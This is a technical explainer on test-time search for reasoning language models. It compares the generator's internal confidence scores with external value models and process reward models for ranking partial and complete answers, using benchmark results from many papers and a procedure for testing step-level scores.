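# When test-time search in reasoning models needs an external value model

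## Background: search over unfinished reasoning and what a score should tell it

Test-time search is a way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model writes several partial lines of reasoning, a scorer compares them, and the system uses its remaining computation on the lines that look most likely to end in a correct answer. It is a form of test-time scaling, or test-time compute, which covers any method that improves accuracy by using extra computation when the model answers. Most of the published evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer, and from open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

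The search depends heavily on its scorer. A system can use *internal confidence*, which are scores from the same model that writes the reasoning, based on either the probabilities it gave to its own words or its written assessment of its work. These scores take little extra computation. A system can instead use an *external value model*, a second model trained to score unfinished reasoning. This model needs training data, takes up memory and makes mistakes of its own, so system builders have to decide whether it is worth having.

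### The search loop

The model that writes the reasoning is the *generator* (many papers call it the policy). A *prefix* is an unfinished piece of reasoning, from the question up to the current point. In each round, the generator proposes several continuations of a prefix, the scorer gives each extended prefix a number, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring ones. The rounds repeat until the remaining prefixes reach an answer, and a final rule picks one of those answers.

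In Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024), Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush ran this loop with Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, at budgets of up to 256. A budget of N usually means the compute needed to write N complete answers. With a budget of four and two continuations per prefix, the search generates four prefixes, keeps two, and extends each in two ways, which brings it back to four.

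The Hugging Face team cut the reasoning at line breaks, so each *step* was roughly a sentence or a paragraph. Line breaks are a poor way to divide the output of reasoning models, which can run to many thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore searches by *block*, a fixed number of tokens, and reports the best results with blocks of 4,096.

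Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, divide the loop into a proposer (the generator) and a verifier (the scorer), which a designer can improve separately. This division helps explain why a search fails. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and sorted the questions into fifths by how often the generator succeeded unaided. No search method made much progress on the hardest fifth, since a scorer can only choose among the lines that the generator writes.

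The loop uses the scorer for *sibling ranking*, which means ordering alternative continuations of the same prefix. Being able to tell easy questions from hard ones doesn't help, because all the candidates in one search answer the same question.

### Value and entropy

The natural thing to rank by is the chance of success. Let *x* be the question, *y* the reasoning so far and *z* the rest of the solution, and let *R* be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The *value* of the prefix under a model π is

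$$V^{\pi}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]$$

In words, this is the share of correct answers π would reach if it finished the solution many times from this point. Wang and colleagues trained their scorer to predict this share, which makes the scorer an *outcome-trained value model*. They counted a completion that hit the length limit as a failure, so a prefix stuck in a loop gets a low value even if every line in it is true.

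The value in the formula depends on π, the model that completes the prefix, because a strong model may reach a correct answer from a prefix where a weak one cannot. Wang and colleagues' value model predicts the success of one fixed model with 1.5 billion parameters, but they also used its scores to guide generators with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Entropy measures something else. If the generator gives probability *p(v)* to each possible next token *v*, its next-token entropy is

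$$H(x,y)=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid x,y)\,\ln p(v\mid x,y)$$

Entropy is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is zero when one token is certain and ln *k* when *k* tokens are equally likely. It measures how varied the possible next tokens are and does not depend on the correct answer, since the formula contains no *R*.

An invented example shows how much the two can differ. The problem is to find the area of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. The answer is 84, and the generator has written the openings of two solutions.

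In prefix A, the generator has miscopied 15 as 16. It is using Heron's formula, which gives a triangle's area from its three sides, and the prefix ends partway through the multiplication, where the next number is almost fully determined. If the generator puts 99.9% on one token and 0.1% on another, the entropy is 0.008 nats. The final answer will be wrong unless the continuation rechecks the question and corrects the number. If 5% of continuations do so, the value of A is 5%.

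Prefix B lists the sides correctly but doesn't yet include a method. The generator is equally likely to use Heron's formula, drop a perpendicular onto the side of length 14, or set up coordinates, and all three methods give 84 when done correctly. The entropy over methods is ln 3, or 1.10 nats, and the next-token entropy is the same if each method starts with a different token. Suppose the three methods succeed 95%, 90% and 85% of the time, with arithmetic slips causing the failures. The value of B is then the average, 90%.

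A search for low entropy keeps A and is right 5% of the time, while a search by value keeps B and is right 90% of the time. Sampling more continuations of A helps little, because four of them contain at least one correct answer only 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴), and a vote among them would nearly always return a wrong answer.

Preferring high entropy would be no safer. If the three routes out of B were guesses from a generator with no coherent line of reasoning, the entropy would still be 1.10 nats, but the value would be close to zero. Entropy is still useful for deciding where to branch, because it shows where a second sample is likely to differ from the first.

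*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) gives a real example. It used the same beam search (a method that extends several prefixes at once) with three generators, changing only the scorer for each. One scorer was perplexity, an internal score that is low when the generator assigned high probability to its own words. The other was a *process reward model* (PRM), an external value model trained on data with a label for each reasoning step.

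| Generator | Perplexity: change in accuracy from width 1 to width 4 | PRM: accuracy at width 1 and width 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | within 0.1 points | 71.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama | −5.4 points | 59.2% to 65.4% |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | 42.3% to 51.2% |

A wider search helped all three generators when it used the PRM, with the weakest gaining most, but was useless or harmful when it used perplexity. However, perplexity is only one of several internal scores, and the PRM runs also used the computation of a second model, so the result does not show that internal confidence scores fail in general.

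### The search methods in brief

- Best-of-N writes N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.
- Majority vote writes N complete answers and returns the most common final answer; a weighted majority vote counts each answer by its score.
- Beam search keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring prefixes after each step or block and extends each of them in several ways.
- Diverse verifier tree search (DVTS) splits the budget among separate trees and keeps the best continuation within each.
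- Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows one tree over many passes, each of which walks down towards branches that have scored well or that it has seldom tried, adds a continuation, estimates its value and updates the branches above.

Beam search and DVTS need a score for unfinished reasoning, but best-of-N and majority vote do not. MCTS can use such a score, or it can generate the rest of the solution and use the outcome instead. The Hugging Face team devised DVTS after looking at the trees that beam search produced and finding that when a single step got a high score, all the remaining paths continued from that step.

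### A short history

The idea of reasoning as search is much older than language models. In the 1950s, Newell, Shaw and Simon described problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) came out of computer Go and later became a core part of AlphaGo.

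*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) brought the idea to language models, using GPT-4 to both generate and score steps. Its best-known test was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4 proposed next equations and rated each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible. The search kept the best five positions at each of three steps.

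This solved 74% of 100 fairly hard games, compared with 4% for ordinary step-by-step prompting and 9% for a majority vote over 100 samples. Part of the reason is that about 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation, and a method that writes straight through cannot go back and change it. Self-scoring also works better in this game than it would on a long proof, which has no quick check. The game is only three steps long, and a few trial sums often show whether a position is hopeless.

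In the same month, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used an external scorer. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and the OpenAI team trained a GPT-4-based PRM on the labels. Using the PRM to choose among finished solutions gave correct answers to 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. A scorer trained only on final answers did slightly better than majority vote, and the PRM clearly beat both.

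The PRM in that work scored only complete solutions, so it never guided a search. Its labels recorded whether a step was correct and reasonable. They did not measure value, because a correct step can still leave a weak generator unable to finish the solution. In 2024, Snell and colleagues came closer to measuring value with a PRM that estimated how often the generator would succeed from each step. They used these estimates to prune unfinished solutions.

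DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, later trained a different kind of generator by reinforcement learning, using no step labels and rewarding only correct final answers and adherence to a set format. The model's answers grew longer and began to include checks, revisions and alternative approaches within a single chain of reasoning.

During training, this model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. DeepSeek kept trained reward models, including PRMs, out of the training on reasoning tasks because it had seen large-scale reinforcement learning exploit their errors. The trained model did much of the external search loop's work within a single piece of text, proposing a route and abandoning it for another without a separate scorer. Sampling several answers and taking a majority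 vote still helped, raising AIME accuracy to 86.7%.

### External search in 2026

Long chains of reasoning are now the standard way to use computation on a hard question. In *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning*, whose current version covers work up to August 2026, Xia, Qin and colleagues (2025) judge that these chains have a higher performance ceiling than search built around older models, especially on olympiad problems.

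The strongest systems often add an external step that selects among whole answers. Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, combines long chains with parallel sampling. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* describes a similar method that reached gold-level results at the informatics olympiad by generating many programs, clustering them by behaviour, ranking them and submitting them in rotation. Strong systems can also use tree search. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* presents a form of MCTS in which several frontier models work on the same problem.

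Search over unfinished reasoning is harder to apply to long chains. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) points out that a "thinking" model tends to sketch the entire argument in a loose preamble, so a step-by-step search has no clear steps to work on. Xia and colleagues list the same problem as unresolved.

Searching over blocks is one way around this problem. Wang and colleagues tested block search on four high-school mathematics competitions, using generators that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. At a budget of 256, the 1.5-billion-parameter generator averaged 45.7% with value-guided search and 39.7% with plain majority voting. At a budget of 64, the 14-billion-parameter generator averaged 61.0% and 59.6%, a gap not much larger than the error bars. So a long-chain model can still gain from an external value model, but the gain may be small.

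The case for search is easier to make with weaker generators. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B, with a PRM guiding its search, matches the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B on three mathematics datasets. This matters to anyone whose hardware cannot hold the larger model. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* reports that its search method, run on an older and smaller model, clearly beat a majority vote by a 120-billion-parameter thinking model. That result covers one method and one kind of task, inferring the most likely explanation from everyday knowledge.

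Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the value of tree search depends on how well its results can be checked. It helps in mathematics and programming, where a numeric checker or a set of tests can confirm the result, and they put typical gains there at 10 to 40% over a single greedy answer. Greedy decoding is a weak baseline, and a majority vote using the same amount of compute would be a stronger one. Wei and colleagues advise against search when the scorer tracks correctness only weakly, when the question is easy, or when scoring uses most of the compute budget.

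Some recent work tries to do without an external scorer during the search. *TSLM* (2026) trains the generator to write the branching tree itself, to avoid the many model calls and external components that tree search requires. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses beam search in which the generator's own token probabilities steer the beam and an external reward model scores only complete answers. In this analysis, beam search has a theoretical advantage over best-of-N. The perplexity results above are a reason to check first whether a real generator's probabilities are good enough to steer the beam.

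## Measuring the model's own confidence

A generator computes a probability for every possible next token as it writes. Perplexity, which did badly in the beam-search comparison above, is the simplest score built from those probabilities. Newer scores use more of the distribution, focus on particular stretches of text, or prompt the generator to evaluate its own output. Several improve accuracy when a system chooses among complete answers.

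### Scores from token probabilities

Let *n* be the number of tokens in an answer, *yᵢ* the token at position *i*, and *pᵢ(v)* the probability that the generator gave to token *v* at that position. The *mean token log-probability* is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i(y_i)$$

Perplexity is *e* raised to the negative of the mean log-probability, so the answer with the lowest perplexity also has the highest mean log-probability. Both measures use only the probabilities of the sampled tokens. Mean entropy, the average of *H* over all positions, uses the whole distribution at each position. Low mean entropy means high confidence.

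Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that measures how far the distribution is from uniform. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary,

$$\text{self-certainty}=-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_i(v)\big)$$

This measure is zero when all tokens are equally likely. The sum weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the result depends heavily on how small the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

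DeepConf, a method that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Deep Think with Confidence*, uses a similar quantity restricted to the *k* most likely tokens, *v₁* to *vₖ*:

$$C_i=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_i(v_j)$$

Here are all four scores for one position in an invented vocabulary of four tokens:

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Log-probability of the likeliest token | Entropy | Self-certainty | DeepConf token confidence (k = 4) |
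|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 3.46 |
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.69 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 2.66 |
| 0.76, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 | −0.27 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 1.96 |

The second and third rows have nearly the same entropy, but self-certainty is more than twice as high in the second, where the generator has almost ruled out two of the tokens. Log-probability ranks the two rows in the opposite order. So "the model's confidence" can mean different things, and a result for one score may not hold for another.

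None of these scores requires generating extra tokens. Self-certainty needs the full next-token distribution at every position, while DeepConf needs only the 20 or so highest probabilities, which common serving software can return.

### Confidence over a stretch of text

An average over a long answer can hide a short bad patch. Fu and colleagues therefore average token confidence over a sliding window *Gᵢ* of the most recent 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and call the result *group confidence*:

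$$C_{G_i}=\frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t\in G_i}C_t$$

*Lowest group confidence* is the lowest window value in the answer, and *bottom-10% confidence* is the mean of the lowest tenth of the window values. *Tail confidence* is the mean of *Cₜ* over the last 2,048 tokens.

Suppose an answer of 20,480 tokens has a token confidence of 15, except for a stretch of 2,048 tokens where it drops to 10, so its mean is 14.5. A second answer with a steady token confidence of 14.5 has the same mean, but its lowest group confidence is 14.5, compared with 10 for the first.

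### Asking the model to grade its work

The system can also add a short prompt after a finished answer to ask the generator whether the answer is right. The generator can reply with a percentage, or with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A third option, known as P(True), ignores the written reply and uses the probability that the generator assigned to "1" (or to "Yes" or "True", depending on the prompt). If that probability is 80% for one answer and 60% for another, the most likely reply is "1" for both, but the probabilities still rank the first answer higher.

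Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, used such scores to weight a vote. An answer with score *cᵢ* gets the weight

$$w_i=\frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

where the temperature *T* sets how much the scores matter. With *T* = 1, the 80% answer above counts 1.2 times as much as the 60% answer. With *T* = 0.1 it counts 7.4 times as much. P(True) scores tend to lie close together, so they need a low temperature, which the team tuned on a tenth of the data.

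Measuring the model's confidence this way takes little extra compute. The generator has already processed the question and the answer, so it only has to process about 20 more tokens and generate one.

The team tested nine models with 2 to 123 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. This table compares four scores at 10 samples per question. Calibration error is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency. The next column shows how often a right answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question.

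| Score | Calibration error | Right answer scored higher | Samples saved against majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Written 0–100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Mean token probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful. Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that gets 95% of easy questions right and 5% of hard ones. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot help choose between two answers to the same question. P(True) was better at that choice, though its 62% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, a majority vote needed 18.6 samples on average to match a P(True)-weighted vote with 10.

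### Self-certainty works better with a vote

Kang and colleagues found that picking the answer with the highest self-certainty was worse than a majority vote on every benchmark where voting was possible. They got better results by ranking the *N* answers by self-certainty and giving the answer at rank *r* a vote weighted by (*N* − *r* + 1)ᵖ, a form of Borda count. When *p* is zero, this is a plain majority vote, and a larger *p* gives the top ranks more influence.

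In their worked example, the correct answer to a shopping problem is 64. Six responses, ranked from most to least self-certain, give 12.5, 64, 64, 50, 50 and 50, so the most confident answer and the most common answer are both wrong. With *p* = 1, the responses get 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 votes in that order, and 64 wins with 5 + 4 = 9 votes, against 6 for 12.5 and 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 for 50.

The gains on real benchmarks were small:

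| Generator and benchmark | Samples | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Borda vote, p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveBench-Math | 32 | 22.01% | 26.25% | 26.69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K (school word problems) | 64 | 88.90% | 90.99% | 90.95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 64 | 56.70% | 63.40% | 64.10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 64 | 45.83% | 50.42% | 50.85% |
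| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH level 3 | 64 | 84.08% | 87.62% | 88.06% |

All three methods used the same samples, so none saved tokens over the others. Counting the votes is essential. When the team instead chose the final answer whose responses had the highest average self-certainty, MATH accuracy at 64 samples fell to 32.94%, because averaging lets one overconfident response with an unusual answer outrank dozens that agree.

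Self-certainty is more useful on its own when matching answers can't be counted, as in code generation, where two correct programs rarely have identical text. On LiveCodeBench, choosing the most self-certain of 64 programs raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.14% to 21.90% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's from 52.12% to 55.43%.

The same experiments included an external value model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was built for math problems. On GSM8K, a math benchmark, it chose among 64 answers with 95.15% accuracy, more than four points above any voting method. On CRUXEval-O, whose questions are about code, its accuracy was 48.61%, lower than that of majority voting, which needs no external model.

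### DeepConf on finished answers

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf with five reasoning models, from 8 to 120 billion parameters, on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, a set of graduate-level science questions. They drew 512 complete chains of reasoning per question and tried two uses of confidence: weighting each chain's vote, and discarding all but the most confident chains before a weighted vote. These are the averages over 23 combinations of model and benchmark:

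| Rule, with 512 chains | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.0% |
| Vote weighted by tail confidence | 83.2% |
| Same, keeping the top 10% by tail confidence | 84.5% |
| Weighted vote, top 10% by lowest group confidence | 84.4% |
| Weighted vote, top 10% by confidence in the first tenth of the chain | 81.9% |

Nearly all of the gain came from discarding chains, since the weights alone barely changed the result. Results also varied widely around the average. Keeping the top 10% of chains by tail confidence raised an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 69.6% to 83.9% on the 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), but it lowered Qwen3-8B from 82.6% to 75.7% on AIME 2025. The losses occur when the most confident chains reach the same wrong answer. Keeping the top 90% is safer but gains almost nothing.

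DeepConf's best-known result is 99.9% accuracy on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 97.0% for majority vote. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about one problem.

### Stopping weak chains early

Filtering finished chains saves no computation, because the generator has already written them. DeepConf's online version stops some of them partway, which makes it a real use of confidence on unfinished reasoning. It works as follows:

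1. The generator writes 16 complete chains for the question.
2. The system records the lowest group confidence of each and sets a threshold. In the aggressive setting, only the top 10% of these chains stay above it throughout.
3. The generator writes further chains, and the system stops any chain as soon as its group confidence falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or when the system has started 512 chains.

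Steps 3 and 4 save tokens for different reasons. Step 4 depends mostly on agreement between chains, and similar rules exist that use no confidence score at all. The table separates the two savings for the aggressive setting:

| Model and benchmark | Majority vote | DeepConf | Tokens saved by stopping chains | Tokens saved with both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2024 | 86.7% | 92.5% | 57% | 78% |
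| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.8% | 77.6% | 57% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 84.8% | 89.5% | 30% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 31% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.5% | 78.1% | 36% | 53% |

The largest token saving that Fu and colleagues report at this budget, 84.7% for GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, also comes from using both rules together. In 8 of the 20 mathematics settings, the aggressive version never matched the majority vote's accuracy with fewer tokens.

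The savings also show roughly how far into a chain the score detects trouble. The threshold should stop about nine in ten of the later chains. If chains have similar lengths, a 57% saving means that the average stopped chain had run for about a third of its full length, and a 30% saving means about two thirds. Confidence measured earlier, in the first tenth of a chain, did not help even with choosing among finished answers.

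DeepConf's task is easier than guiding a search. It compares a chain's confidence with a threshold set by other complete attempts at the question, whereas a search must rank several continuations of the same prefix. DeepConf also doesn't have to allocate computation among branches. If it stops a good chain by mistake, other chains can still supply the right answer.

It is also unclear whether the score measures more than chain length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to sample 16 chains for each of 500 problems. It measured AUC within each problem, the chance that a randomly chosen correct chain scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). On the harder benchmark, MATH500, lowest group confidence had an AUC of 0.585, while preferring shorter chains had 0.715. After a correction for length, the confidence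 score's AUC fell to 0.486.

The reason is partly statistical, since a minimum over a longer chain has more chances to be low. Averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth the dips away, because confidence drifts slowly. When Mallappa extended a chain's prefix from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens on MATH500, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74, but it fell by only 0.15 with the same tokens in random order.

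Early stopping brought no benefit in this audit. With half the compute of 16 full chains, the best stopping rule reached 88.4% on MATH500, while sampling fewer chains reached 90.0%. The model was small, only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers, and many chains were shorter than one window. The audit therefore doesn't overturn Fu and colleagues' results on larger models and harder problems. But tests of early stopping should include both a length rule and a smaller number of chains as baselines.

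### Why complete answers are easier to score

One reason is that averaging over more tokens reduces noise. If the errors in token scores were independent, the average over a 4,000-token answer would be ten times less noisy than the average over a 40-token step. But Mallappa found that the scores drift slowly, so neighbouring scores are not independent and the real reduction is less than tenfold.

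A complete answer also includes the steps that follow a mistake, which can help show that the answer is wrong. In an example from Kang and colleagues, one response factorises a quadratic equation incorrectly and another uses the quadratic formula correctly. The wrong response follows logically from its bad factorisation, but its self-certainty stays low in the steps after the error. Self-certainty averages 14.49 for the wrong response and 17.02 for the correct one. A scorer that is given only the first step cannot use this later evidence.

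The generator's confidence in its final answer is also informative. *Confidence as a Reward* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured it by averaging the generator's probabilities over the final-answer tokens only, ignoring the reasoning. On RewardMATH, where the task is to find the one correct solution among ten, answer confidence with Qwen2.5-7B picked the correct solution 27.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the probability of "Yes", 13.3% for a written grade and 2.1% for perplexity. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The method can't score most unfinished prefixes, because they have no final answer yet.

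*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a model's confidence at different positions in its output distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question. It tested five reasoning models on AIME and graduate-level science questions. The main confidence score was the *logit gap*, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. This score was close to chance on the opening tokens and most useful on the last ones. Even the final-answer tokens gave a weak signal, with an average AUC of 0.633.

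Finally, a vote can correct individual scoring mistakes. Taubenfeld and colleagues consider a question with two possible answers and a model that is right 60% of the time. A majority vote needs 40 samples to be right 90% of the time, but if correct answers count double, fewer than 10 samples are enough. The scores can be wrong about some samples as long as they shift the total toward the correct answer. A search can't correct a scoring mistake that makes it delete its only good prefix.

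For the same reason, whether a vote succeeds is weak evidence of how good the scores are. Zhou and colleagues give the example of four wrong responses that agree, each with a score of 1, and a correct response with a score of 2. The scores rank the responses perfectly, but the wrong answer still wins by 4 to 2. Conversely, a vote can succeed with useless scores if most of the samples are right. Because voting results cannot establish whether the scores are good, the next section covers tests of individual steps.

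### Combining confidence with voting in 2026

Zhou and colleagues used confidence early in a chain to decide how many chains to write, because it is a fairly good sign of how hard the question is. Their system samples until 32 chains have a high enough logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens, up to a limit of 256 chains. It then ranks the chains by their logit gap over the last 500 tokens and uses the ranks as vote weights.

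This reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a fixed 256-chain majority vote, and used 17.6% as many tokens. The early scores accounted for the token savings, but on their own they lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a point. The late weights raised accuracy by 1.1 points on average, with a gain of 2.6 points for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and none for the larger.

Other papers report varying gains from weighting votes by confidence. *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) weights each chain by how its confidence changes as it progresses, and reports an average gain of 5.4% over majority vote and 1.7% over DeepConf's tail filter. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that DeepConf-style weights hardly changed a vote among 128 chains unless the system discarded 90% of them. In *From Hidden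 States to Stated Confidence* (2026), which trained a model to state its confidence, weighting raised the model's score on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA from 78.59% to 79.05% with 16 samples. Choosing the model's single most confident answer gave 77.75%.

Votes also fail when the samples share a mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found only a weak correlation between agreement and correctness. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

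Systems that mix generators have a further problem, because a confidence of 15 from one model may not mean the same as 15 from another. *Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having a judge model compare answers in pairs, which requires extra calls to that model.

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) tested these scores on five recent reasoning models and four mathematics and science benchmarks in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*. The within-problem AUC of DeepConf's tail score ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 for GPT-OSS-120B, but from 0.35 to 0.42 for Ministral3-14B, which means that Ministral's wrong chains usually scored higher than its correct chains for the same problem. Across all the models, the AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.72 for P(True) and from 0.44 to 0.61 for a stated percentage. A builder therefore has to test a confidence score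 on the actual generator before using it, even for voting.

Iwase and colleagues' alternative also needs no second model, but it uses extra tokens. They cut each finished reasoning chain at three quarters of its length, have the generator rewrite the ending, and give more weight to answers that reappear. On a set of science olympiad problems, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced its correct answers 66% of the time and its wrong ones 22% of the time. The method had the highest AUC in 15 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Counting the rewritten endings, the weighted vote needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens to match the majority vote's best accuracy.

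## Testing whether confidence can tell good steps from bad ones

A builder who wants confidence to guide a search should compare the confidence scores of individual steps with labels for whether each step was good. The builder should also make this comparison among alternative next steps from the same point in a solution, because a score can separate good steps from bad ones across a whole benchmark and still rank those alternatives poorly.

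### How to run the test

The procedure starts with existing labels and then moves to the generator's own reasoning:

1. Take a set of solutions in which people have labelled the steps as correct or incorrect. In each wrong solution, keep the steps up to and including the first mistake and drop the rest, because they build on an error.
2. Run the generator over the solutions and compute the confidence score of every step.
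3. Compute the AUC for telling correct steps from incorrect ones, counting ties as half.
4. Sample some prefixes from the generator's own reasoning, with several continuations of each.
5. Have the generator finish each continuation many times. The share of correct endings estimates its value.
6. Compare continuations only with their siblings. For each pair with clearly different values, check whether the better one has the higher score, and average the results over all prefixes.

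AUC depends only on how the scores are ordered, so squeezing them all into a narrow range changes the calibration error but not the AUC. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUC because a model's stated percentages are often on the wrong scale.

Finishing the continuations takes the most compute, and it is easy to run too few. With 16 continuations each, the estimates for two sibling steps that both have a true value of 50% will differ by chance, and that difference has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Some confidence scores also take a lot of compute. For some of its baselines, *ReProbe* (2025) had to sample ten alternative steps at every position.

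*MedCoast* (2026), a system for biomedical questions, builds the kind of pairs needed to test a confidence score. It labels each point in a reasoning tree mainly by the share of paths below it that end in a correct answer, and it pairs two points only if they continue from the same parent. It uses these pairs to train a scorer.

An invented example with four candidates shows why the sibling comparison matters. The generator has finished each candidate ten times.

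| Candidate | Prefix it continues | Confidence score | Correct endings out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.8 | 9 |
| 2 | A | 0.8 | 7 |
| 3 | B | 0.2 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 0.2 | 1 |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Candidates scored 0.8 succeed 80% of the time, and candidates scored 0.2 succeed 20% of the time. The AUC is 0.80 when all 40 endings are pooled but 0.5 among siblings, because candidates that extend the same prefix have equal scores. A search that has to extend prefix A can therefore only choose between candidates 1 and 2 at random, and it has the same problem at prefix B.

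Real confidence scores show a milder form of the same gap, at least on complete answers. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores on five models, and in all 20 combinations the score separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For both Qwen3 models and the larger Gemma 4 model, negative entropy had a within-question AUC near or below the chance level of 0.5. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and found a similar gap on every dataset. The probe stayed well above chance within a question, but most of its overall AUC came from differences between questions.

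*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) is a counterexample. It estimates confidence from a record of the model's own earlier attempts. Among attempts on questions of equal difficulty, the estimate still beat chance in 35 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. However, the method scores finished attempts and, unlike a plain entropy score, uses a record of earlier ones.

Beam search can tolerate some ranking mistakes because it keeps several prefixes. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* requires the best prefix's likelihood to compare well with its rivals' at each depth, but one version of the result allows exceptions if there are fewer of them than places in the beam. More samples cannot make up for likelihoods that generally favour the wrong prefixes. So it is worth recording both the AUC and how often the search would keep the best sibling.

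### Entropy changes and the first wrong step

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *InfoDensity*, ran the first half of this test. They took solutions from ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with human labels for each step, and used 2,516 problems from four subsets, ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. Five models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters then read the solutions. If *Hₜ* is the average token entropy over step *t*, the score was the fall in entropy from the step before:

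$$\Delta H_t = H_{t-1}-H_t$$

The hypothesis is that a correct step makes the model more certain about what comes next, while a mistake does not. The results barely supported this. Across all models and subsets, the AUC for telling correct steps from first mistakes ranged from 0.489 to 0.531. At best, if a correct step and a first mistake were paired at random, the correct step would show the larger fall in uncertainty about 53 times in 100.

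Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, ranged from −0.02 to +0.12, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect.

When Wei and colleagues averaged the entropy curves of whole solutions, correct solutions did end at lower entropy than incorrect ones for every model and subset. They left out the final step of each solution, which mostly states the answer. The decline in entropy was weaker for the two Qwen3 models on MATH and Omni-MATH, for reasons the team could not establish. Because these curves are averages over many solutions, they don't show how often a single solution's curve would correctly indicate whether that solution is right.

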